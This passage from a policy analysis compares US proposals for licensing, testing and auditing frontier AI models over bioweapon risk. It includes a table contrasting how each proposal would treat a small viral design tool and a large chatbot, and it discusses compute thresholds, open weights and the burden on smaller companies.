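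Anthropic and OpenAI both have money at stake. They are preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and investors may pay more for a company that seems safe and whose legal duties are predictable. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai make this point about Anthropic and add that safety claims and commercial interests can reinforce each other. When OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen its AI safety law, an expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of the reason. Both companies already do much of what they propose, so a mandate would cost them less than it would cost a rival that does not.

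This explains some of the proposals' details but doesn't make the proposals bad. For example, OpenAI would accept compulsory tests but not a government veto, which could cost it the most.

### Private auditors and several layers

*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes instead that the government define the outcomes frontier models must achieve and license private auditors to enforce them, using technical standards from NIST or CAISI. One outcome might be that a biology graduate who spends 50 hours with the released model can't get working help with any of ten listed tasks. The company could choose how to meet that target, and the auditor would check whether it had. Once the American system worked, treaties would extend it to other countries.

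Private auditors could grow faster than CAISI and pay salaries that compete with the AI companies'. The danger is that companies will hire the most lenient auditor. Anthropic's framework suggests rating evaluators on their rigour and assigning good ones at random. Economists tested a similar system in the Indian state of Gujarat, where some factories were randomly assigned pollution auditors who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors reported far more honestly than auditors chosen and paid by the factories, and the factories they audited polluted less. The spot checks might work less well for AI, because a judgement about biological risk is harder to check than a pollution reading.

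RAND's August 2026 strategy relies less on any single check. It is designed for pandemics at least ten times as large as COVID-19, and its nine mitigations are meant to detect, disrupt or deter an attacker. If three checks each stopped half of all attackers, only one in eight would get past all three, provided the checks were independent. They may not be. RAND identifies a risk that a model could help someone get around the controls on materials, which would weaken the checks at both the model and the supplier.

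### Two models, side by side

Suppose a university trains a design tool on viral genomes with 2 × 10^23 operations and is about to post the weights. Meanwhile, a company with billions in revenue trains a chatbot with 5 × 10^26 operations and keeps the weights on its own servers. Early tests suggest that either model could help someone make a dangerous virus.

| Proposal | Trigger | Overseer | Penalty | Design tool | Chatbot |
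|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney framework | Over 10^26 operations, and general-purpose or for biology and similar fields | One of four options | Not specified | Missed | Needs a licence |
| S. 5616 | Same, if Americans can use the model | New Commerce office | Up to $1 million a day; prison | Missed | Office may block it |
| S. 2938 | Over 10^26 operations | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | Missed | Tested, but a bad result can't block it |
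| S. 3952 | None | CAISI | None | CAISI may assess public weights | Tested if the company agrees |
| Anthropic | Over 10^25 operations, plus high revenue or spending | Unnamed agency | Fines that rise with revenue | Missed | Audited; agency may be able to block it |
| OpenAI | The few most capable laboratories | CAISI | None named by Lehane | Missed | Tested, with no veto |

All the proposals with binding duties cover the chatbot but not the design tool, which falls short of 10^26 operations by a factor of 500 and of 10^25 by a factor of 50. The Romney texts mention models built for biology, but cover them only if they also pass the computing threshold. Evo 2, a much larger design tool, would not be covered either. However, both Senate bills cover people who modify a large model, so a group that built its tool by fine-tuning an open-weight model already above the threshold would probably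 have to comply.

Although S. 3952 is the weakest of the three bills, it would do the most about the design tool because CAISI could assess the public weights. But CAISI can already do that, and only after the public can download them. The Belfer Center's auditors would examine the chatbot, but they would examine the design tool only if the government classed it as a frontier model. RAND's approach might still stop a user of the tool later, for instance when he orders DNA.

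### Thresholds, tests and open weights

For biology, the most serious fault in these proposals is that they miss small specialised models. A computing threshold is attractive because a developer knows how much computing it used and an official can check. Anthropic admits that the amount needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and both it and OpenAI see a case for thresholds based on what a model can do. But nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it, so officials would still need a simpler measure for choosing which models to test.

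For design tools, that sign could be the training data. The university's tool would have crossed the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's 2023 order. Congress could instead cover any model, whatever its size, that is trained on a large collection of data on viruses that infect people. Very few academic groups build such models. They could register and get a free test from CAISI before publication, which would take some weeks but cost little. CSIS found in 2025 that only a handful of design tools had any safeguards, so CAISI would have plenty to advise on.

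A regulator that relied on test scores would block some harmless models, because such scores overstated how much the models of 2025 would help beginners in a laboratory. It could also approve dangerous models if the testers asked the wrong questions.

A regulator has good reason to match its response to the strength of the evidence. It could respond to a worrying test score by requiring stronger safeguards or limiting release to vetted users, and keep outright bans for the clearest cases. Judging safeguards is also easier than predicting harm, because testers can try to get past them. Such testing is not much use for an open-weight model, since a user can remove the safeguards.

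Open weights also make the timing of tests crucial. Both Senate bills treat an open release as deployment, so the test would come before copies spread. Anthropic's power to restrict a model already in use would achieve little once thousands of people had copies. Lehane warns against letting safety policy become "open-weights policy by another name", and he is right that most open models are well behind the frontier. But a dangerous open model needs a stricter check before release than an equally dangerous closed one, because the closed one can be withdrawn or repaired afterward.

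An American licensing requirement would not stop a Chinese company from posting a model online. S. 5616 would have covered such a model if Americans could use it, but its fine would have been very hard to collect. Foreign open models therefore limit what any of these proposals can achieve, and they strengthen the case for checks on DNA and laboratories, which work regardless of where a model was developed.

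### Incumbents, researchers and the administration

Vice President J.D. Vance argues that people should be sceptical when big technology companies call for regulation, because heavy rules crush start-ups and strengthen the large companies that can afford to comply. CSIS reports his argument but replies that calls for greater security make sense for biological weapons. It adds that even Mark Zuckerberg, who usually opposes AI regulation, accepts that this danger deserves special attention.

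The size of the covered companies is a better answer. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so these rules wouldn't affect a small start-up. Vance's worry has more force for a company close to catching up with the leaders. Under S. 5616, it might wait 90 days for a review while its rivals sold models that had already passed. Under S. 2938, it would owe at least $1 million a day for a violation, with no lower rate for smaller companies. A year of those fines would be under 2% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year, but they would soon bankrupt one earning $50 million. Anthropic's revenue-based fines are fairer.

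The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements, such as the testing framework in its June order and the September accord. S. 3952 is closest to this position. But in June the administration also imposed a licence requirement through an export letter to Anthropic, with no published test and little chance of an appeal. A statute like S. 5616 would give companies more protection than they had in June, because officials would have to explain a ban and consider an appeal.

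A three-month delay would also affect scientists who use these models for legitimate research. A vaccine team could usually keep working with the previous model while officials reviewed the new one, but in the first weeks of an outbreak it might urgently need the new one. The Romney framework's tiers offer a way to avoid this delay. Known laboratories could get supervised early access, as Anthropic's cyber partners did with Mythos 5, while everyone else waited for the review to finish.
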